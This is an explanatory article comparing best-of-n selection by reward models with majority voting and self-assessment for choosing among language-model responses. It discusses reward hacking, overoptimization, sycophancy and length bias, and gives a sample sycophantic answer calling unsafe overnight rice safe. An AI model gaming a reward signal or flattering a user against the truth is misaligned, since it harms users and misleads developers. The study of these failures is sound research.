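# Whether selecting responses by consensus or self-assessment avoids reward-model exploitation

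## Choosing among samples with and without a reward model

A large language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Engineers use this to get better answers without changing the model, by sampling several responses and keeping one. Researchers call the model that produces the responses the policy, and define it as a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. A selector is any rule that picks one response from the samples.

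The usual selector is a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers typically train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, fitting the scores so that a larger gap between two responses means a higher probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe best-of-n sampling as an algorithm that draws n responses independently from the policy, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. They call that score the proxy reward to distinguish it from the true reward, which is the quality that developers wanted and usually cannot compute.

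Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, note that a good reward model often needs as many parameters as the policy itself, that its scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data, and that optimization can exploit its errors. A selector that relies on agreement among the samples, or on the policy's own assessment of them, has no reward model to exploit, though it may still have errors of its own.

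Suppose a user writes, "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. It's fine as long as I fry it really hot, right?" It is not fine, because bacteria in warm rice can leave a toxin that frying does not destroy. The policy produces these four responses.

| Response | Text | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Short | "No, throw it out. Rice left out overnight can contain a toxin that survives frying." | Discard |
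| Long | The same warning, after three paragraphs on frying pans and how refrigerators work | Discard |
| Agreeable | "Exactly right! High heat takes care of it, so fry it well and enjoy." | Eat |
| Polished | A heading and five crisp bullet points, among them "Prioritize freshness" and "Trust your senses" | None |

### The failures at issue

Length bias is a selector's preference for longer or shorter responses beyond what their quality justifies. A selector with the more familiar bias, toward longer responses, would return the long response about the rice. Because longer answers are often better, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) held correctness fixed in *One Bias After Another*. They padded correct solutions to school math problems and checked whether reward models still ranked them above wrong solutions as often as before. Some recent reward models erred toward brevity, so the definition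 covers both directions.

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user, or giving way to them, at the expense of the truth. Fein and colleagues distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. A selector that penalized all agreement would discard correct answers whenever the user had guessed correctly.

Stylistic flattery means winning a high score through tone, formatting or polish instead of content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated such features by rewriting a response to increase one of them while keeping the rest roughly constant. In one example, about exercise, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis". The new wording adds nothing useful, so any gain in score comes from the jargon.

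Overoptimization depends on how many samples one selects from. Khalaf and colleagues define its threshold as the point past which more samples raise the proxy reward of the selected response but lower its true reward. Four samples about rice will rarely reach that point. Ten thousand might include, say, a response that repeats "safety first" forty times and scores above every sensible answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups the main failures under verbosity, sycophancy, fabricated reasoning and overoptimization.

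Selecting responses without a reward model is suspected of causing two other failures. One is overconfidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, and overconfident when its confidence is higher than that. The other is self-preference, a judge model's excess preference for its own response over an equally good one from another model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gave early grounds for suspecting both, noting that models tend to find their own samples more plausible. Yet the models it studied, most of which had no preference training, could still tell many of their correct answers from their incorrect ones, and they were well calibrated once the prompt contained worked examples. Self-preference in the strict sense also cannot decide among the four rice responses, because all four come from the same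 policy, though it can make a poor set of samples look acceptable.

### Selectors without a reward model

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer among the samples. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many reasoning attempts from a model, extracted the final answer from each and counted them. The method needs no labels or second model, but the answers must come from a fixed set, and drawing more samples only makes the vote more likely to return the answer the policy favors. In the rice example, two responses advise discarding the rice and one advises eating it, so the vote selects the right advice but doesn't determine whether the user sees the short response or the long one. If most of the policy's samples had agreed with the user, the vote would have returned the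 bad advice.

Similarity-based consensus extends the idea to answers that are worded differently in every sample. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, convert each answer into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meaning. They then return the answer nearest to the weighted average of these vectors. If the inner product of two vectors measures their similarity, this is the answer with the highest weighted average similarity to the whole set. Choosing answers this way is known in machine translation as minimum Bayes risk decoding.

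Other selection methods estimate confidence from the probabilities that the policy computed while generating each response. Likelihood selection returns the response whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. Self-certainty uses the full next-token distribution at each step, and scores a response by the average distance of these distributions from the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally probable.

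A selector can also use the model's own assessment of each response. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the token "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is a confidence level that the model writes out, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". With either measure, the selector returns the response with the highest value.

A model can also rank its own samples by reading all of them in one prompt and naming the best. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which the model picks the most consistent response. On two summarization benchmarks, overlap with reference summaries mostly rose by about 1 to 2.5 points when the model was told to pick the most detailed response instead. The instruction therefore sets a standard of quality, and a padded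 response could count as the most detailed. Language models can also favor sycophancy when they judge responses. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models acting as judges chose the more sycophantic of two responses about 75 to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

Finally, in re-checking, the model reviews an answer it has already given and keeps or revises it. The revised answer may not be among the original samples.

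### Selecting from a policy and training one

Arguments about these methods often merge two questions: whether selection exploits a signal's errors while the policy stays fixed, and whether a policy learns to game the signal when developers use it as a training reward. The optimization pressure on the signal is very different in the two cases.

A selector can only return a response that the policy has produced. If a response has probability p, it appears at least once among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n times p. Therefore, no selector can make a response more than n times as likely as it was. A misleading response that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts has about a 0.4% chance of appearing among four samples and about a 63% chance among a thousand.

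Training has no such ceiling. The usual objective rewards a high score and penalizes distance from the starting policy, with a weight β on the penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard solution, in which the ideal trained policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores 10β above another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Real training only approximates this ideal, but any habit it instills stays in the policy and can show up on prompts outside the training set.

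A signal can look sound on a fixed set of responses and still fail once a policy trains on it. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning against a strong reward model, subtracting a penalty for every hundred tokens to remove the incentive to write long responses. The responses became shorter but also more confident in their wording, while accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and held steady on a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. The experiment modified a learned reward rather than replacing it with consensus or self-assessment, so it does not prove that those signals fail in the same way, but it documents a case of the trade-off that critics suspect, in which reducing length bias increases overconfidence.

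Kang and colleagues plotted several confidence measures against response length, using 64 samples per math question from a fixed model. The other measures rose with length, but self-certainty hardly did. They concluded that models cannot manipulate self-certainty by writing longer, emptier reasoning. The plot is good evidence about selecting among that model's responses, but manipulation would come from training, and a model trained to raise its self-certainty could produce responses unlike any in the plot.

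An intrinsic reward is a training reward computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without labels or a separate reward model. Training on one raises a further difficulty, because the reward changes along with the policy. If a model trains on its own majority vote, each update changes both the answers and the majority vote used to score them. Training may only cause sharpening, in which probability moves toward responses the model already favored. It may also cause collapse, a lasting fall in true accuracy while the intrinsic reward stays high or rises.

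### Why the highest score is usually too high

Even when the policy is fixed and the score is unbiased, meaning right on average, picking the highest-scoring response favors responses whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) made this argument about business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, and the top estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Selection therefore creates a bias, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate on average.

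In a simple example, the true quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Each score equals true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The variances add, so scores have a standard deviation of about 14.1. The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of sixteen is 1.77 above it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives these constants and a formula for the share of the top score's lead over the mean that reflects true quality. That share is s²/(s² + e²), where s² is the variance of quality and e² is the variance of the error. The variances are equal in this example, so the share is one half.

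| Responses sampled | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 57.3 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 12.5 |

When the score is noisier, less of the winner's lead reflects a real difference in quality. If the standard deviation of the error were 20, only a fifth of it would, and if all the responses were equally good, none of it would.

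This argument doesn't require a learned score. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrote their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and kept the rewrite that answered the most test questions correctly. That score is a simple count and involves no reward model. When they selected on only 16 questions, the winning rewrite's real lead over its rivals was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. A vote share from a handful of samples is noisy in the same sense, and so is a token probability or a stated confidence used to estimate correctness.

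Overestimating the winner's quality does not by itself amount to overoptimization. In the table, the winner's true quality rises with every increase in the number of samples, and the highest score remains the best bet. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that selecting for ever higher scores raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound, the error is independent of quality, and extreme errors are rare enough. Quality can fall if extreme errors are too common or if the errors depend on the response, as they do when a score gives every agreeable answer a bonus. Averaging repeated measurements does not remove such a bonus, and more samples only give the selector more agreeable answers to choose from.

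An error that all the responses share doesn't affect which one is chosen. If a model overstates its confidence by 20 points on each of the four rice responses, the same response still wins, but anyone who takes its confidence score at face value is misled. Overconfidence distorts selection only when it is uneven, for instance when the model overstates its confidence more for the agreeable response than for the short one.

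## Best-of-n with a reward model as the standard of comparison

To replace the reward model in best-of-n sampling, consensus or self-assessment has to outperform best-of-n with a reward model. How well that baseline performs depends on how accurate the reward model is and how strongly best-of-n optimizes for its scores.

### How far selection moves from the policy

A response's percentile u is its rank by score among all the policy's possible responses to a prompt, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single sample is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. With 64 samples, the best one is in the top 1% of scores about 47% of the time.

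The usual measure of distance from the policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each selected response, one takes the logarithm of the factor by which selection raised its probability, and then averages over the selected responses. For best-of-n the factor is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and log u averages −1/n over the winners, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the policy is log n − (n − 1)/n when scores never tie and no single response has much probability, and at most that otherwise. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.6 for 4 samples, 3.2 for 64, 5.2 for 512 and 8.2 for ten thousand, so each doubling of n eventually adds only about 0.7. The formula does not depend on the source of the score, so for the same n, best-of-n by self-certainty or P(True) moves just as far from the policy as best-of-n by a reward model. The methods differ only in which responses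 become more likely.

### When more samples make the winner worse

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known curve of this kind in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained proxy reward models on its preference labels. As a proxy selected from more responses, the gold score of the selected responses first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

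Khalaf and colleagues studied when this must happen. The winner's expected true reward is the average of true reward over percentiles, weighting percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. They proved that this average has at most one turning point as n grows, so it either rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose true reward is 0 in the bottom half of scores, 1 from the 50th to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Expected true reward is then 0.49 with one sample, 0.90 with ten, 0.06 with 500 and nearly 1 with 100,000. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a version that holds for this example, in which the curve of expected true reward over n has no more turning points than the curve of true reward against score percentile. If true reward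 rises with the score up to some percentile and falls from there to the top, the curve over n has a single peak, so if a second sample helps at all, expected true reward must rise and then fall as n grows.

Extreme errors can lower quality among the highest-scoring responses. Gui and colleagues analyze this effect when scores equal a bounded quality plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, more samples keep improving the selected response. The improvement levels off if the errors have exponential tails, and with heavier tails the selected response eventually becomes no better than a random sample. If errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones, even normal errors can make the selected response worse than random. In one such simulation, true reward fell at high n even though the score had a rank accuracy of 0.83. They also prove that no curve measured up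 to a given n can rule out a decline at larger n.

Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging, which means relying less on the highest scores. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a calibration set of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the n at which expected true reward stops rising. Alternatively, one can keep n fixed and choose each response with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Setting λ to zero gives a random pick, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

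In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more samples, a well-chosen λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences, as Gao's team had done. Hedging kept the true reward at its peak when it would otherwise have fallen. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was to ignore the proxy. Unlike majority voting, calibration requires true scores from people or a stronger judge.

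### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

Tuning n does not always get the most out of a reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the response that best-of-n selects with the responses of some better policy. Two quantities matter in this comparison. The first, ε, is the root-mean-square error of the reward model's scores on the original policy's samples. The second, coverage (C), is the ratio of a response's probability under the better policy to its probability under the original, averaged over the better policy's responses. A low C means the original policy already produces good responses fairly often.

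If quality lies between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most C/n + ε√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks with n because good responses are more likely to appear in a larger sample. The second grows because selection can make a response up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error among the selected responses can reach nε². The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3), while the best possible method could achieve about (Cε²)^(1/2). With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.13 and 0.04. Both are worst-case guarantees, and best-of-n will do better when the reward model's errors are harmless.

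The gap closes if the better policy does not make any single response more likely by a factor much larger than C. Questions with right and wrong answers can meet this condition. For example, if the original policy is right 5% of the time and the better policy is the same one restricted to right answers, every right answer becomes exactly 20 times as likely. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why ordinary best-of-n did well in many of their tests.

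Their alternative applies pessimism, which means discounting uncertain rewards. It gives each response a weight that rises linearly with its score above a cutoff, instead of always taking the top one. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. They compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using up to 8,192 samples per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample.

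| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Only the OASST difference is clearly larger than the margins of error, even though the pessimistic method's setting was tuned. Using a better reward model improved accuracy more than using a poor one more carefully. The theory also covers scores computed from the policy itself, so a self-assessment with the same ε and C has no better guarantee than a reward model.

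### How common the fall is

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied pessimism to individual scores. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary samples from the policy. The network predicts these activations poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward as a penalty. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was OASST. They trained the network only on GSM8K questions, so they used the other two tests, on harder math and general reasoning, to check whether the penalty also worked beyond GSM8K. Each cell gives accuracy in percent at the best n and then at 512 samples.

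| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The method in the last column is the most relevant to consensus methods because it ignores the reward and returns the most typical response, as measured by the reward model's activations. It beat selection by reward on all three tests, but part of the advantage may come from formatting. In one example, OASST ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 responses even though it did not use the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. OASST is also the weakest reward model in the previous table, so outperforming it is not especially hard.

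Gui and colleagues studied a wider range of reward models. They used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four policies, and paired 13 learned reward models with five tasks, for 65 combinations. For each, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate than average in six combinations, all of them in code generation. In one of the six, accuracy peaked at two samples and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by 32. In three others it fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

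On held-out prompts, this comparison of the top scores predicted well where limiting n would help. It ranked a case where a limit helped above one where it didn't 98% of the time, compared with 97% for ordinary ranking accuracy, a difference within the margin of error. If a developer already knows that a reward model ranks responses badly on some task, the new statistic therefore adds little information about whether there is a problem, though it does help show at which n the problem starts.

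In a separate test, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH-500. None of four recent reward models showed a statistically supported fall in accuracy when given the question and answer in the usual format. But Yu and colleagues report a fall on GSM8K for every reward model they plotted, including two small recent ones. The two studies used different policies, and Yu's team sampled up to 512 answers. Together, the studies suggest that accuracy falls in some settings but not all, and that a fall is more likely with weak reward models, unfamiliar tasks and hundreds of samples.

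### Length, agreement and style among the winners

Best-of-n selection can change the length of the responses users read with little effect on accuracy. Fein and colleagues measured length bias among 64 responses to each of 512 everyday prompts. Within a prompt, the correlation between score and length ranged from −0.06 to +0.17 across five reward models. If scores and lengths were jointly normal, the response chosen by the most length-biased model would be about 0.4 standard deviations longer than average. The correlation averaged 0.10 in magnitude within prompts and 0.32 when responses to different prompts were pooled. The pooled figure is less relevant because some prompts call for longer answers and best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. On GSM8K, removing most of the length signal from the reward models raised best-of-64 accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

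Sycophancy was a larger problem. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that preference models often favor responses that agree with the user over correct ones. Fein and colleagues tested five current reward models on questions where the model scored the correct option highest when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. An attempt to remove this tendency also reduced agreement with users who were right. The test used fixed answer options, so it does not measure how often best-of-n selects a sycophantic response. That rate also depends on how often the policy's samples agree with the user, which preference training can increase.

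Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one stylistic feature. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. For lists, they disagreed about 15% of the time, even though preference models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs. A strong preference for a format is therefore not necessarily a bias, because people may share it.

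These were pairwise choices, but in code generation, the top-scoring failures in a larger set show a similar pattern. Among the incorrect programs that Gui and colleagues examined, the top-scoring ones were about 13% longer than the rest. They were more likely to come with explanatory prose and a description of what the function does, but less likely to include examples or tests. The comparison is descriptive, so it cannot show that these differences caused the high scores. Reward models also tend to favor confident wording.

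An outside reward model can also favor some policies over others. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave somewhat higher scores to text that was more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. A policy from that model's family could benefit from this bias even when it doesn't judge its own responses.

### A fair comparison

The evidence partly supports the argument that most of these failures come from careless use of reward models. In the six bad combinations from Gui and colleagues, capping n at a value chosen on half the prompts raised accuracy on the other half by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Choosing responses with softened probabilities gained just as much. Across all 65 combinations, the gain from capping n was under one point, because most combinations needed no correction.

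Better training also helps. *reWordBench* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to be robust to changes in wording. When the responses they selected differed in length by at most three tokens, a judge model rated the robust model's selection better 58% of the time on one set of prompts and 57% on another. Each comparison used only 100 to 250 pairs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

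Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, which reduces errors that differ between the models but not the ones they share. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A method that beats only OASST at 512 samples has therefore beaten a badly run baseline. The fairer opponent is a strong reward model with a tuned n or a penalty on unusual responses, with the cost of its calibration labels counted against it. Three measurements then allow a comparison between selectors:

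- **Accuracy against n.** The curve should start from a single sample and extend to the largest n that anyone intends to use, since a rise up to 32 samples says nothing about 500.
- **Length of the winner against the average sample for the same prompt.** *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) plots the lengths of best-of-n winners in this spirit, and finds that a corrected reward model selects short responses more often than an ordinary one. As in the padding test by Fein and colleagues, the comparison should hold correctness fixed.
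- **Share of winners that agree with a user's false belief, next to the same share among all samples.** If 25% of the policy's samples tell the user that the rice is safe and 40% of the winners do, selection has added 15 points of sycophancy. If both figures are 40%, the selector has added none, but it has not protected the user either.

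## Majority voting on final answers as samples are added

Majority voting ignores everything in a response except its final answer. Wang and colleagues begin with worked examples in the prompt, each of which reasons toward a result and ends with "The answer is" and the result. The policy imitates this format when it samples n responses. A parser then reads only what follows the phrase, taking the first number for an arithmetic question and the whole string for a commonsense one. If aᵢ is the answer in response i, the vote returns the answer a with the largest count

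Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(·) is one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. With 40 samples, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The much weaker UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

The parser can distort the vote count. If it treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers, it splits their votes and a wrong answer can win. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options per question. The number dropped to four after the analysis excluded responses that named none of the options.

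The formula also doesn't specify how to break ties. If the selector breaks them at random, adding a second sample doesn't help. The two samples either agree or force a random pick between them, so each answer wins exactly as often as it would with one sample. Ties become rare as n grows, but only slowly if the two leading answers are equally likely. A developer who breaks ties by length or with a reward model reintroduces the biases of those signals on the questions where the vote is closest.

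### What a vote can and cannot reward

In majority voting, two responses to a math problem that both end in 42 each add one vote for 42, even if one has two lines of working and the other has four pages with headings and an introduction. Changing the tone of either response would not affect the result as long as its final answer stayed the same. But a reward model scores the whole text, so any feature of the text can raise the score.

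Length can still affect the vote indirectly, because a response that reaches its token limit before giving an answer isn't counted. Voting doesn't reward length, but the response shown to the user may still be longer or shorter than the average sample. If the developer picks at random among the responses that gave the winning answer, the pick will on average be as long as a typical response with that answer, and some answers take more work to reach than others.

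Voting does not protect against an irrelevant feature that changes the answers themselves. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding (2026) in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the vote's accuracy from 50% to 29%. Part of the agreement among samples had come from an option's position rather than its content. Similarly, if a policy tends to agree with the user, the answer the user favors can win the vote.

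### The limit and how fast the vote reaches it

Let p(a) be the probability that a single response ends in answer a, summed over all the reasoning paths that lead to it. As the number of samples n grows, each answer's vote share converges to p(a), so the vote converges to the modal answer, the one with the highest p(a). This can differ from the greedy answer, because a correct answer that the policy reaches by many paths can have the highest total probability even if greedy decoding follows a path to a different answer.

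Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as samples are added, accuracy on a set of questions tends to the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is right. They call this share a ceiling, which is slightly misleading, because accuracy can be higher with few samples and then fall toward it. Greater variety among the samples doesn't necessarily raise this limit. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that variety helps a perfect checker, which needs only one correct sample. Variety helps a vote only if it makes the correct answer more likely than every rival.

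This limit separates voting from best-of-n. As samples are added, best-of-n selects responses from further up the score distribution and its KL divergence from the policy keeps growing, while the divergence for voting levels off. If the developer shows a random response from the winning group, then in the limit each response with the modal answer becomes 1/p(a) times as likely, where p(a) is the policy's probability of that answer, and all other responses have probability zero. The divergence is then log(1/p(a)). For a modal answer with a probability of 20%, that is 1.6 nats, about the same as best-of-n with 12 or 13 samples.

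The speed of convergence depends on the gap Δ between the probabilities of the two leading answers. After n votes the expected lead is nΔ, while random fluctuations in the lead grow only with √n, so the lead exceeds the noise once n is around 1/Δ². *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li et al., 2025) proves matching upper and lower bounds of this order for the case where the correct answer leads. A gap of 0.7 takes a few votes to settle, and a gap of 0.1 takes hundreds. The paper also shows that best-of-n needs only about 1/Δ samples, since one correct sample is enough. However, this result assumes a reward model that scores the correct answer above all others, so the comparison leaves out the reward-model errors that make best-of-n risky.

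The gap is not the whole story. According to *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023), the chance that the runner-up ties or beats the leader after n votes is at most

2·exp(−n(√p₁ − √p₂)²),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two answers. Take a gap of 0.05. If the answers have probabilities of 10% and 5%, the exponent is about seven times as large as with 52.5% and 47.5%, so the vote settles much sooner. The formula applies equally when the leader is wrong, in which case more votes make the error more certain.

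### How more votes can lower accuracy

In a hypothetical test, every question has two possible answers. A sample is correct with probability 0.85 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote.

| Votes | Questions at 0.85 | Questions at 0.45 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
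| 101 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 1,001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The easy questions improve quickly and then have nothing left to gain, while the hard ones keep getting worse. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, used this kind of model to explain why voting sometimes rises and then falls. Starting from an odd number of votes, two more can change the outcome only if the leader is ahead by one and both go to the other answer. With 2m − 1 votes already cast, the resulting change in accuracy on a question is proportional to

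(p(1 − p))ᵐ(2p − 1),

where p is the chance of a correct sample. The constant of proportionality is the same for easy and hard questions, so one can compare the gain, 0.7 × 0.1275ᵐ, directly with the loss, 0.1 × 0.2475ᵐ. Going from one vote to three, the gain is more than three times the loss. From three to five it is still almost twice as large. From five to seven the loss is slightly larger, and it stays larger from then on, so accuracy peaks at five votes.

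The curve resembles reward-model overoptimization, but no score keeps rising as accuracy falls. The closest equivalent to a score in voting is the winner's share of the votes, which on average can't rise as votes are added. It starts at 100% with one vote and tends to p(a) for the modal answer, which is 85% on the easy questions and 55% on the hard ones. It can't rise on average because the shares among n votes are the average of the shares in the n subsets that each leave out one vote, and the maximum of an average is never more than the average of the maxima. More votes thus correct the overestimate that comes from picking a winner, whereas best-of-n selects for higher scores as samples are added.

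In the example, the fall also comes entirely from mixing two kinds of question. Accuracy on any single question with two possible answers moves in only one direction as votes are added. If there are more possible answers, accuracy on a single question can rise and then fall, because the correct answer first beats scattered errors and then loses to one wrong answer that is slightly more common.

If a wrong answer is the most probable one, the correct answer has a probability below one half, so majority voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 percentage points compared with a single sample. The wrong answer it returns is also the one a user would most often get from a single sample, whereas best-of-n can select a response that the policy almost never produces.

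### Coverage and voting in experiments

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often voting fails to select a correct answer that was sampled. They defined coverage as the share of questions with at least one correct sample, which is unrelated to the probability ratio C in the theory of best-of-n. On 128 problems from the MATH competition set, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tested three ways of choosing an answer: a plain vote, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting and the reward model therefore both missed most of the new correct samples.

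Coverage can overstate a model's ability, since a model guessing at random would eventually answer every multiple-choice question correctly. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in open-ended math. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers on GSM8K and judged over 90% of them valid.

Bay and Yearick compared coverage with voting on public collections of samples, including those from Brown's team.

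| Test | Model | Samples per question | Coverage | Voting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 88% | 45% |

On MATH-500, the accuracy of majority voting had almost stopped improving by 64 samples, when it was well above the single-sample accuracy of about 27%. The small model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the questions, so most of the vote's successes came from questions the model usually got wrong. Voting worked on those questions because the wrong answers were scattered while the correct samples agreed.

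Accuracy has also fallen with more samples on real questions. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo check 500 claims, choosing one of four verdicts for each. Accuracy rose and then fell as they went from 2 to 1,000 calls per claim. On one claim, the correct verdict had a probability of 67%, so the vote settled on it. On another, the correct verdict had a probability of 34% and a wrong one had 56%, so adding calls made the vote more likely to pick the wrong verdict.

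Results on newer reasoning models are more favorable. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers per question from each of 11 open models on four hard tests. With GPT-OSS-20B, voting was more accurate with 100 samples than with 10 on all four. They estimated that its accuracy on the AIME 2025 math competition would approach 90.0% as samples were added without limit. A weighted vote that added one weaker model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, reached 93.3%, but that is a difference of one question out of 30.

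Komiyama and colleagues also save computation by stopping early. After each sample, their algorithm estimates how strongly the votes indicate that the leading answer is the policy's most probable one, reserving some probability for answers that have not yet appeared. It stops once the evidence is strong enough. Three identical answers can be enough for one question, while another needs many more samples. However, the test only identifies the most probable answer, which may be incorrect, so sampling also stops quickly when the policy consistently gives the same wrong answer.

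Reasoning models may be especially prone to repeating the same wrong answer. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question from two sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning mode on and off. Both modes of each model used the same weights, so differences in training could not explain the results. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average across the ten comparisons.

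These effects roughly offset each other. In a wider set of eight models, voting over eight samples on MATH-500 raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. In both groups, this removed about a quarter of the errors made with one sample. Voting therefore still seems to help reasoning models, although the errors that remain are harder to outvote.

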